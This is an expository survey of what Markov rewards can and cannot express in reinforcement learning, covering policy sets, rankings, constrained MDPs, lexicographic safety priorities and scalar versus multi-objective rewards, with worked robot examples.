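With a reward on rooms, the policy always ties with its opposite, which goes to the wrong room from both starting points. If x and y differ, always going to the better room beats both policies. The policy is weakly optimal only if x and y are equal, and then every policy ties. The reward on actions avoids this problem because taking the door to X can earn reward in one room and not in the other.

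A reward on states can do the same if each state also records the previous room and the last action. "In X, just arrived from A" and "in X, just arrived from B" are then different states and can have different rewards. If the reward for arriving in X from A or in Y from B is 1/0.9 (about 1.11), the four policies have the same values as in the last column. One step later, the state records only that the robot stayed in the same room, and its reward is 0.

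The extra memory has to show which room the robot started in. Adding a clock to the state would not help, because the robot arrives in X at the same time from either room.

Whether a designer may enlarge the states depends on the problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) treats the states and actions as fixed and examines what Markov rewards can express. It leaves aside rewards on histories, partly because they raise the question of whether the states must also change. The states can be fixed for practical reasons. If the reward comes from a camera that shows which room the robot is in but not how it got there, no setting of the reward will make the policy strictly optimal. A second camera at the doors would fix this.

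Rewards that depend on the action also count as Markov, so a proof that some Markov reward makes a policy strictly optimal does not show that a state-only reward can.

### When the claim is true

If ties count, every policy is optimal for some reward, whatever the reward may depend on, because all policies tie when the reward is 0 everywhere. If ties do not count, this claim is false for policies that randomize in situations that come up. For policies that do not randomize, whether it holds depends on the kind of reward. The table assumes runs have no fixed time limit, since a deadline can make the best action in a state depend on the time left.

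| What the reward may depend on | Which policies some reward makes strictly optimal |
|---|---|
| Current state | Only some of those that do not randomize; going to X from A and to Y from B is an exception |
| Current state and action | All that do not randomize and whose actions depend only on the current state |
| Whole history | All that do not randomize |

Skalse and colleagues head their result "Any Policy Can Be Made Optimal". This is correct because their rewards may depend on actions and their definition of optimal allows ties. The result does not imply that every policy has a reward that depends only on the original states and ranks that policy strictly above the alternatives.

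## Checking whether a reward can capture a set or ranking of policies

A reward can make the right policy optimal and still rank the other policies badly. Suppose a robot on a small grid with one goal cell and one burning cell earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The quickest route to the goal is optimal, but walking into the fire earns 0, the same as never leaving the start, which any designer would much prefer.

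How an objective ranks suboptimal policies matters because training often stops short of the optimum. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to judge objectives by how they rank all policies, not only by which one they rank first.

### Three richer targets

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* imagines a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. Alice can specify the task in three ways:

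- A set of acceptable policies: every policy in the set must score higher than every policy outside it.
- A ranking of policies, which may contain ties and may leave some pairs uncompared.
- A ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For example, Alice may want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

The policies here are deterministic and depend only on the current state, and the reward must be Markov. A policy's score is its value from the starting state, and a trajectory's score is its return.

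A reward can capture a set of acceptable policies in a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, all the acceptable policies must be optimal, so they have equal value. In the loose sense, their values may differ as long as each is higher than the value of every unacceptable policy.

### Two rooms and two buttons

The paper's main example has two states and two actions. We can picture it as a robot that walks back and forth between a left room and a right room, starting on the left. In each room it presses a red or a blue button before moving on. It has four policies, named by the button it presses on the left and then the one on the right: red-red, red-blue, blue-red and blue-blue.

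Suppose Alice accepts everything except blue-blue. If the other three policies are all optimal, red and blue must both be best in the left room, because one optimal policy presses red there and another presses blue. The same is true in the right room. Blue-blue then presses a best button in both rooms, so it is optimal too, which makes the strict version impossible.

The loose version is easy to satisfy. With a reward of 1 for each red press, 0 for each blue press and a discount factor of 0.9, the policy values are 10 for red-red, 5.26 for red-blue, 4.74 for blue-red and 0 for blue-blue.

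If the robot should press each button in exactly one room, only red-blue and blue-red are acceptable, and no reward can satisfy even the loose version. Red-blue can beat red-red only if blue earns more than red in the right room, but blue-red can beat blue-blue only if red earns more than blue there. According to the paper, changing the transitions or the discount factor doesn't make it possible.

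The four policies form 15 non-empty sets. A Markov reward can express 9 of them in the strict version and 13 in the loose one. The two sets it cannot express in either version are {red-blue, blue-red} and {red-red, blue-blue}.

A more natural task with the same problem is to go all the way around a room, clockwise or counterclockwise, without turning back. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* uses a grid in which the state is only the robot's cell. If both ways around were optimal, a step in either direction would be optimal in every cell, so a robot that paced between two neighboring cells forever would be optimal too. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which the state doesn't include.

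The general theorem is that for each of the three kinds of target, some decision process has a target of that kind that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho restate the result for sets as holding in any finite process, which is too strong. A process with one state and two actions has only three non-empty sets of policies, and a reward can express each by assigning 1 to the acceptable actions and 0 to the rest.

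### Finding the reward or showing there is none

The paper also gives a test that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. The test works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights are the policy's discounted visits, meaning how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The weights for the two rooms are as follows:

| Policy | Red on the left | Blue on the left | Red on the right | Blue on the right |
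|---|---|---|---|---|
| red-red | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| red-blue | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| blue-red | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| blue-blue | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The test for the strict version then has four steps.

1. Compute the discounted visits of every acceptable policy.
2. Do the same for their neighbors, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
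3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value and every neighbor to have a value lower by at least some margin.
4. Find the rewards that make the margin as large as possible. If the margin is positive, these rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

The last step is a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which we maximize a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. (The rewards need an upper and a lower limit, since otherwise doubling them would double the margin.)

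We can work through the test by hand when red-blue and blue-red are the acceptable policies. In the table, their rows add up to the same totals as the rows for the unacceptable policies, red-red and blue-blue. The two pairs therefore have the same average value under any reward. The unacceptable policies cannot both have lower values than the acceptable ones, so the margin cannot be positive.

Checking only neighbors saves a lot of work. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each has only 8 neighbors, so a set of two acceptable policies has at most 16. Neighbors are enough because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. When these changes turn an unacceptable policy into an acceptable optimal one, they pass through a neighbor of the acceptable set that is at least as good as the starting policy.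 So if every neighbor is worse than the acceptable policies, every other unacceptable policy is too.

The same reasoning quickly rules out some sets. If a reward can express a set, we can get from any policy in it to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. The clockwise and counterclockwise policies differ in every cell, and all the policies between them are unacceptable, so no reward can express this set, even in the loose version.

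Similar linear programs can check whether a reward captures a ranking of policies or trajectories. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the process and the number of policies or trajectories listed. That list can be very long, since 10 states and 4 actions allow about a million policies. The polynomial time also depends on letting rewards take any value. If each reward must be 0 or 1, finding a reward function that produces a given ranking is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

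If Bob might be in any of several environments, Alice can combine their constraints into one linear program to look for a reward that works in all of them. The program may have no solution even when each environment has a suitable reward. In the paper's example, Bob should take action 1 in state X and action 2 in state Y. In one environment, action 1 keeps him in his current state and action 2 moves him to the other, so if he behaves correctly he ends up staying in X. In the other environment the effects are swapped, and he ends up staying in Y. A reward that depends only on the state would have to favor X in the first environment and Y in the second. A reward that also depends on the action avoids this conflict because it can favor action 1 in X and action 2 in Y.

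### How often random tasks fail

To see how common such failures are, the researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small random processes and applied the test. By default, each process had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set had two policies. The researchers varied six features one at a time and tested 200 sets for each setting.

In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. A suitable reward existed more often for the loose version than for the strict one. Fewer sets had one as the sets grew larger and as their policies differed more, which fits the two-room example. The researchers caution that these trends may be specific to the processes they chose. The tasks were also drawn at random rather than chosen because someone wanted them, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real task would fail, but it does show that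 failures are not limited to specially constructed cases.

A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward found this way. The agent moved on a 4-by-3 grid with a goal and a fire, and it slipped sideways with probability 0.35. Under the two acceptable policies, an agent next to the fire aimed at right angles to the direction it needed to go and relied on slipping to make progress, so it never risked slipping into the fire.

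The researchers trained a simple learning program 50 times for 250 episodes of 10 steps each. With the designed reward, it quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and ended up with slightly different behavior on average. This comparison favors the designed reward because the researchers computed that reward from the policies they were looking for.

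### What a memory of the past repairs

The button task becomes easy to capture with a reward if the robot remembers the last button it pressed. It can then earn 1 for each press that differs from the one before. Red-blue and blue-red earn nothing on the first press and 1 on every later one, for a value of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Red-red and blue-blue have a value of 0. If the state records the last two presses, the reward can depend on the state alone. The robot circling the room needs to remember only its last direction, and can earn 1 for each step that continues in it.

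If the transitions involve no chance and the starting state is fixed, a reward on histories can express any ranking of policies that don't randomize, as long as policies with the same trajectory are ranked equally. This is because each of these policies produces exactly one trajectory, and we can give each trajectory any score we like.

Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences need no such memory. These preferences must satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference.

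The axiom concerns what happens when we add the same step t at the start of two histories, A and B. It requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step, such that the following two lotteries are always equally good:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B alone
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A alone

For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a robot delivers coffee or sorts mail, and t is a stop to recharge. The robot can plan to recharge first only if it gets the coffee job, or only if it gets the mail job. If γ(t) is 1, the robot must be indifferent between these plans, even if it much prefers delivering coffee, because both plans give it the same chance of recharging and the same chance of each job.

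If γ(t) is 0.9, recharging first multiplies the difference in value between the jobs by 0.9. Suppose coffee is worth 10, mail is worth 4 and recharging itself is worth nothing. After recharging, the jobs are worth 9 and 3.6. With a fair coin, the robot prefers to delay mail, because that plan is worth 6.8 on average and delaying coffee is worth 6.5. The axiom offsets the discount by giving probability 0.526 to the job that follows recharging and 0.474 to the other, which makes both plans worth 6.63.

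Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward r and discount γ represent them, with

utility of (t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × utility of h.

The discount can vary from step to step instead of being fixed. The theorem also has a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Since γ(t) is never negative, adding the same first step to two histories can make them equally good but cannot reverse their order. The button task requires such a reversal, because the better button to press on the right is the one that wasn't pressed on the left. If the state records the last button, "right room after red" and "right room after blue" are different states, so the two comparisons no longer conflict.

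### What no memory can repair

Adding memory to the state can sometimes let a reward capture the best policy but not the rest of the ranking. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. A policy's score is its average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so the variance is zero and the score is 1. This better policy requires the agent to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of the fifth axiom and solve it by adding the first reward to the state.

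However, this score also violates independence. A guaranteed total of 2 scores 2 and a guaranteed total of 0 scores 0, but an even gamble between them scores 1 − 3 = −2, lower than both. An expected return would put the gamble in between. So even with a perfect memory, an expected return cannot reproduce the variance penalty's ranking of all lotteries.

Objectives about variety can have the same problem. If we want a robot to visit many rooms within one run, we can reward it for each room it enters for the first time in that run. But suppose it visits only one room per run, either the left or the right, and we want its visits spread evenly over many runs. Choosing each room half the time gives the greatest variety, but the expected return of that policy is the average of the returns for always going left and always going right, so it cannot be higher than both.

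Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) study such objectives in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* and point out that they generally can't be written as the expected sum of fixed rewards. Their method recalculates the reward as the policy changes. When the objective is variety, rooms that the current policy visits less often have higher rewards.

Subramani and colleagues give another example, in which the designer wants a certain trajectory to have a probability of at least 0.5 but doesn't care about any increase beyond that. If scores on trajectories make a probability of 0.5 better than 0.4, they also make 0.6 better than 0.5.

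When only finitely many trajectories are possible, a ranking of lotteries over them must violate continuity or independence if no scoring of the trajectories can express it. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such a violation counts against these two axioms or against the objectives that violate them.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the axioms don't fit living things. They accept that having several drives is not a problem by itself. If hunger changes how much food matters, for instance, the state can include hunger. But they reject completeness because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that no single scale can rank. This argument is about evolution as a whole, and a grasshopper never has to choose between being a grasshopper and being grass, so its own preferences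 could still be complete.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 methods of stating objectives. They count one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for all 289 ordered pairs, including each method paired with itself. Five of the methods form a chain in which each can express everything the previous one can and more.

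| Way of stating the objective | Example that the previous one cannot express |
|---|---|
| Markov reward | (start of the chain) |
| Reward machine, which adds a finite memory | Press a different button each time |
| Average of any score on whole trajectories | Press the red button at some point, however late |
| Any numerical function of the discounted visits | Give a trajectory a probability of at least one half |
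| Any ranking of the discounted visits | Some strict priorities among several goals |

In the third row, a robot that presses the red button with a tiny probability at each step will almost certainly press it eventually, so the objective is 1. The objective drops to 0 when that probability reaches zero. A reward machine with discounting cannot produce such a jump, because a tiny change in a policy changes its expected return only slightly.

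The researchers suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical to optimize in general. Their construction matches an arbitrary function of the discounted visits by combining expected returns, using a separate reward for each triple of state, action and next state.

The comparison covers policies that depend only on the current state, though they may randomize. The order changes when policies can use memory. Suppose two robots each toss a coin to choose whether to press red or blue first. The first robot then alternates buttons forever, while the second keeps pressing the same one. Both have the same discounted visits, so no function of those visits can distinguish them. But the reward for switching buttons gives the first robot a value of 9 and the second a value of 0.

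### Several rewards with minimum totals

Several rewards, each with a minimum total, can also express the button task. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives each press of one button, say blue, a first reward of 1 and a second reward of −1. Each press of red earns 0 on both. A policy is acceptable if its first total is at least 2 and its second is at least −8.

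In effect, the discounted number of blue presses must be between 2 and 8. It is 0 for red-red, 4.74 for red-blue, 5.26 for blue-red and 10 for blue-blue, so only the two acceptable policies qualify. A single reward with a single minimum could exclude red-red or blue-blue, but not both.

Miura proves that this method works for every set of policies that don't randomize, provided no acceptable policy has the same discounted visits as an unacceptable one. It needs at most one reward per unacceptable policy. This is because the discounted visits of a policy that doesn't randomize are never a mixture of other policies' visits, so one reward and one minimum can always exclude an unacceptable policy while keeping all the acceptable ones.

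However, the agent now has to meet minimums rather than maximize anything. A robot that picks a button at random in each room often presses the same button twice in a row, but it also qualifies because its expected discounted total of blue presses is 5.

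## Constraints and strict priorities that one reward cannot express

Designers often want a robot to meet certain minimum requirements and then do as well as possible at something else. A delivery robot might have to deliver as many parcels as it can while keeping its average number of collisions below a limit. The standard model for such tasks, the constrained Markov decision process, has one reward to maximize and one or more other rewards whose expected totals or long-run averages must reach given thresholds. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) treats these tasks as part of a larger class of goals, which depend on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. The paper shows that a fixed Markov reward cannot express this class.

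### Watching two rooms

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example, which we can picture as a robot moving between three rooms, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or go back to R0. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0.

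One solution is to toss a fair coin at every step to choose between the two possible moves. In the long run, the robot then spends exactly a third of its time in each room. No policy lets the robot spend more time in R0 without spending too little in R1 or R2.

The obvious way to turn this task into a single reward is to give the robot 1 for each step in R0, w₁ for each step in R1 and w₂ for each step in R2. The robot then behaves as follows.

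| Weights | Best policies | Time in each room |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Leave R1 and R2 at once | Half in R0, and at most a quarter in R1 or in R2 |
| w₁ above 1 and above w₂ | Stay in R1 | All in R1 |
| w₂ above 1 and above w₁ | Stay in R2 | All in R2 |
| Both exactly 1 | Every policy | Anything |

The other ties don't help. For example, if the weights are equal and above 1, the best policies spend almost no time in R0. The coin-tossing policy is optimal only when both weights are 1, when every policy is optimal.

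No Markov reward can make only the correct policies optimal, because every Markov reward has an optimal policy that uses neither memory nor randomness. Such a policy always takes the same action in R0, so it neglects R1 or R2.

### Penalty weights as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by letting the weights change while the robot runs. Each weight starts at 0 and never drops below it. After every block of steps, the weight for R1 rises if the robot spent less than a third of the block in R1 and falls if it spent more. The weight for R2 changes in the same way.

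In one of their runs, a block has 10 steps and the adjustment rate is 0.5. The weight for R1 rises by 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, if the robot spends no time in R1 during a block, and falls by 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.33, if it spends the whole block there. Once the weight is above 1 and above the weight for R2, the robot stays in R1, which lowers the weight until the robot leaves. The weight therefore records how far the robot has fallen behind on its visits to R1.

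The enlarged state consists of the room and the current weights. During training, the robot learns the best policy for each setting of the weights, as if the weights were fixed. The weights change only once the robot is in use. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the robot then meets all the minimums with probability one, provided some policy could exceed every minimum. The average main reward also comes close to the best possible, and the shortfall shrinks as the adjustment rate is lowered.

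However, the robot never settles on a correct policy. At any moment it is following a rule such as "always leave R1" or "always stay in R1", and either rule would violate the constraint if the robot kept following it. The designer must therefore keep updating the weights after training.

In a larger task, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 test runs of the method met these minimums over 200,000 steps. A more common method keeps training the policy while the weights change. It also met the constraint on average in the three-room task, but it reacted slowly to changes in the weights. In one run, a weight passed 1 after about 382,000 blocks, but the robot's behavior didn't change until about 390,000.

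The robot's reward depends only on the enlarged state and the action, but the robot does not maximize the sum of this reward over the run because it ignores how the weights will change. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, give the agent a fixed reward whose sum it does try to maximize. Their state includes a running total of how far the agent has fallen behind its minimum. A function assigns a penalty to each value of this total, and the penalty is zero if the agent is not behind. At every step, the agent earns the ordinary reward minus the change in this penalty. These changes add up to the final penalty, so the return is the total ordinary reward minus the penalty for the final shortfall.

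They prove that, with high probability, the total violation and the total loss of reward grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. If a run is 100 times longer, these totals are about 10 times larger, so the violation per step falls to about a tenth. The agent gets closer to satisfying the constraint as runs get longer, but may still violate it somewhat in any particular run.

### A cycle that meets the constraint

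If the robot can remember where it has been, it doesn't need to flip a coin. It can repeat the six-step cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, which spends two steps in each room. It only has to remember which room it was in one step earlier. When it arrives in R1 or R2, it stays for one more step and then leaves. From R0, it goes to whichever of R1 and R2 it did not just come from.

The compliance reward for these rules makes the cycle optimal, but its ranking of other policies has little to do with the constraint.

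| Policy | Time in R0, R1 and R2 | Meets the constraint | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Yes | 1 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Repeat R0, R1, R1 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | No | 0.67 |

The coin-tossing robot meets the constraint just as well as the cycle does, but it earns less than a robot that never visits R2. So the reward enforces one way of meeting the constraint but does not express the constraint itself.

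If the constraint applies to expected shares of time, no other reward on histories can express it either. Suppose the robot tosses a single coin at the start. On heads it repeats R0, R1, R1 forever, and on tails it repeats R0, R2, R2. This policy meets the constraint because it spends an expected third of its time in each room. Its expected return is the average of the returns for the two cycles, so at least one cycle earns at least as much as the policy, even though each cycle on its own violates the constraint.

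This policy neglects one room in every run, which is probably not what the designer wanted. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee that covers the time spent in each room within a run.

A reward with memory works better when the limit applies to each run separately. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalizes every run whose total cost exceeds the limit. With an infinite penalty, the optimal policy is the best one that never exceeds the limit. In one example, an electric car must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station.

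A finite penalty can keep violations rare. Suppose the best policy without a limit on total cost has an expected return of 100, and the best policy that never exceeds the limit has 80. The limit is 10, and the penalty for exceeding it is 40 times the total cost, so each violation subtracts at least 400 points. A policy that exceeds the limit in more than 5% of runs loses more than 20 points on average, but it can gain at most 20 over the policy that never does. The optimal policy therefore exceeds the limit in at most 5% of runs, though another policy that also stays within 5% may have a higher expected return before the penalty. Jiang and colleagues show that if the penalty does not depend on the size of the cost, the optimal policy is also the best one for some cap on the probability of a violation. The designer cannot choose that cap directly, because it depends on the penalty and the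 task.

### Strict priorities

Some designers don't want to trade any safety for speed. They want the robot to choose the safest plan and to compare speed only when plans are equally safe. This is called a lexicographic order because a dictionary sorts words the same way, by their first letter and then by their second only to break ties.

If each quantity can take only a few values, a single number can reproduce a strict priority order. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) does this by giving each rule its own range of binary digits within the number. For example, suppose a plan can involve up to 3 collisions and up to 7 minutes of delay. We can define its penalty as 8 × collisions + minutes, so even the longest delay cannot outweigh one collision.

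If both quantities vary continuously, no such number exists. Suppose a score u(x, y), where x is a plan's safety and y its speed, always ranked plans in lexicographic order. At each safety level, a plan with speed 1 would have to score higher than one with speed 0, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different safety levels cannot overlap, because every plan at the safer level must score higher than every plan at the other. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as safety levels. But we can put all the fractions in a numbered list, which is impossible for all the safety levels between 0 and 1. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) concludes that no method of combining a path's costs into one number can solve such a problem exactly.

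Chance causes the same difficulty even when there are only a few outcomes, because probabilities vary continuously. Suppose one plan is never late but has a 10% chance of a single collision, while another avoids collisions but always arrives one minute late. If the penalty is 8 × collisions + minutes late, the risky plan averages 0.8 and the safe plan 1. Minimizing the average penalty therefore selects the risky plan, even though a strict priority on safety requires the safe one.

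Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, exactly when we can represent them by a list of utilities in order of priority. To compare two lotteries, we average each utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and use the first utility whose averages differ. If continuity also holds, one utility is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

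Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the theorem with a finite list of utilities. A finite list is enough for finitely many outcomes, but infinitely many can require an infinite list. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, extend the idea to preferences that may be incomplete as well as discontinuous.

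Preferences determine the utilities in the list less precisely than they determine an ordinary utility. For example, adding 1,000 times the safety utility to the speed utility changes no preference, because the speed utility matters only when two lotteries are equally safe, and the addition is then the same for both.

### Safety First

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many utilities a given set of preferences requires. Shakerinava and colleagues give a simple condition that leads to exactly two. They assume that some outcome is critically unsafe and state an axiom called Safety First, under which any lottery with a positive chance of that outcome is worse than any lottery with no chance of it.

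Suppose a courier robot prefers an on-time delivery to a late one, and a late one to injuring somebody. Continuity requires some gamble between an on-time delivery and an injury to be exactly as good as a late delivery. Under Safety First, any chance of an injury, even one in a billion, makes the gamble worse than a late delivery. If the chance is zero, the gamble is just an on-time delivery, which is better than a late one. No gamble is exactly as good as a late delivery, so continuity fails.

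They assume continuity only for lotteries whose outcomes are all safe, and they assume the other three axioms for all lotteries. They prove that a safe outcome then has utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). Averaged over a lottery, the first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the second is the ordinary expected utility, with the unsafe outcome counted as 0. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* has a similar earlier theorem, in which continuity holds on part of the set of options.

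| Route | Chance of injury | Utility if nobody is injured | Two-part utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1% | 10 | (−0.01, 9.9) |
| Winding | 1% | 8 | (−0.01, 7.92) |
| Slow | 0.9% | 1 | (−0.009, 0.991) |

The slow route ranks first because it is the safest. The short route comes next because it is as safe as the winding one and its second number is higher.

To turn these utilities into rewards for single steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called memorylessness, which is closely related to the temporal γ-indifference axiom of Bowling and colleagues. It requires that past events not affect the robot's ranking of possible futures, unless an event ends the process. If e is a safe event that does not end the process and τ is what follows, the utility is

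u(e, then τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂(τ)).

Here u₁(τ) is minus the chance of a later injury, so 1 + u₁(τ) is the chance of staying safe. Suppose the robot earns 5 points now, then has a 90% chance of safely earning 10 more and a 10% chance of causing an injury. Without discounting, the utility of what follows is (−0.1, 9), and the utility of the whole run is (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 9) = (−0.1, 13.5). The 5 points already earned count at 90% because all runs that end in an injury are equally bad, however many deliveries came first.

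### Whether a large penalty is enough

One might object that we don't need two-part rewards, because we could use an ordinary reward with a very large penalty for injuries. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) defend this approach for tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and calculate how large the penalty must be.

The calculation uses D, the longest expected time any policy takes to finish, and C, a measure of how much the policies differ in their chance of failure. Here we can take C to be the smallest nonzero difference. If the reward per step is between −1 and 0 and D is 10 steps, expected returns differ by at most 10 points. If C is 0.01, a riskier policy's chance of failure is at least 0.01 higher. With a penalty of K for failing, the riskier policy loses at least 0.01 × K on average and gains at most 10, so any penalty above 1,000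 makes the safer policy better. If two policies are equally likely to fail, their expected penalties are equal and the ordinary return decides between them.

In any known finite problem with bounded returns, a large penalty can produce the same best policy as a strict priority. Such a problem has only finitely many policies that use no memory or randomness, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in their chances of failure, and a large enough penalty makes that difference outweigh any gain in return. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any penalty smaller than the one they calculate leads to unsafe behavior. This is too strong, because the agent may need no penalty if the safe route is already the shortest.

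But the size of the penalty needed depends on the problem. If the smallest difference in the chance of failure is 0.001 rather than 0.01, a riskier policy could gain 10 points while adding only 0.001 × K to the expected penalty, so guaranteeing safety requires a penalty above 10,000. For any fixed penalty, we can construct another environment in which the difference is small enough to make the riskier policy optimal. The two-part reward works in all of these environments without adjustment. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

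Even in one environment, a penalty that selects the right policy may not rank all the other policies as a strict priority would. Suppose the penalty for failure is 2,000 and the robot has three policies. Two are perfectly safe, with returns of 0 and 10, and the third has a return of 10 before penalties and a 1% chance of failure. A robot that uses the third policy once in every thousand runs and the better safe policy otherwise has a 0.00001 chance of failure, so its score is 10 − 0.02 = 9.98. The worse safe policy scores only 0, but a strict priority on safety ranks it higher because it never fails.

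A larger penalty can also make learning slower. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal on a grid without falling into lava. A random action replaced the agent's chosen one with probability 0.25. Small penalties led to more failures, while large ones made the agent take longer to settle on a policy. Their method therefore adjusts the penalty during training, based on the range of rewards and values the agent has encountered so far.

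Balogh (2026) points out in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* that a fixed penalty can work when the agent's other values are bounded but fails when they can grow indefinitely. Multiplying those values by a positive factor for acceptable behavior doesn't solve the problem either, because a large enough value can outweigh a small factor.

### The argument that scalar reward is not enough

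Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue more generally against a single reward. They respond to *Reward is Enough*, in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximizing a reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Vamplew and colleagues accept a role for rewards but argue that agents should have several and keep them separate.

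One of their arguments is that a weighted sum can miss a good compromise. Suppose three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two rewards. With any weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. A designer who wants both returns to be at least 3 therefore cannot select the compromise by choosing weights. But if the agent may toss a coin to choose between the first two policies, its expected returns are (5, 5), which is better than the compromise on both rewards. The argument is stronger when each run has to achieve the balance, because the coin toss balances the returns only on average.

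A scalar reward cannot represent a lexicographic order over all plans when the quantities involved are continuous. As the penalty calculation shows, it can still select the best policy in a known finite problem, so an agent with one reward need not behave badly in a particular environment.

Their biological examples are less convincing on this point. Pain requires an immediate response, while an animal can put off eating for hours or days, so they conclude that one signal could not combine pain and hunger. But a single reward can depend on both if the state includes them.

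The practical argument for separate rewards is that priorities can change. An agent that has learned about safety and speed separately can adopt a new balance almost immediately, while one that has only received their sum may have to learn again because it cannot tell how much came from each. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a single reward is a list with one entry. However, an agent cannot use a list of rewards to choose actions until somebody specifies how to compare the lists, for example by weights, minimums or strict priorities.

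### What each objective gives up

Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint on an expected quantity violates both independence and continuity. Suppose a robot must keep its expected number of breakages at 0.1 or less and otherwise maximize profit. A careful plan earns 5 with no breakages, while a fast plan earns 10 with 0.2 expected breakages. The robot prefers the careful plan because the fast one exceeds the limit.

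If each plan is mixed with an even chance of doing nothing, the careful mixture has an expected profit of 2.5. The fast mixture has an expected profit of 5 and 0.1 expected breakages, which is just within the limit, so the robot now prefers it. Mixing both plans with the same third option has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

Continuity fails at the limit. Suppose the robot ranks a plan with a profit of 5 and 0.1 breakages, exactly the limit, above a plan with a profit of 2 and no breakages, and ranks both above certain breakage with no profit. If we mix the first plan with any chance of certain breakage, however small, the mixture exceeds the limit and is worse than the second plan, so there is again no break-even point at which the two are equally good.

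Constrained problems may require randomization because independence fails. When independence holds, a mixture of plans cannot be better than every plan in it, so the robot never needs to choose between plans at random. Under a constraint, a mixture of a fast plan that violates the limit and a plan that achieves nothing can be better than either.

The best policy for a constrained problem can also depend on where runs start. In an example from Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the agent must maximize a main reward while keeping the average of a second reward at or above 0. Each run starts in a left or a right state, and only the first step counts. In the right state, the agent earns 1 on both rewards. In the left state, it can stay and earn 0 on both, or move right and earn 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second.

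If 60% of runs start on the left, the right-hand starts contribute 0.4 to the average of the second reward. The agent can lose that much on the left and still meet the constraint, so it should move right from there with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If 80% of runs start on the left, the probability falls to 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. How the agent should act on the left therefore depends on how often runs start elsewhere, even though it faces the same choice in both cases.

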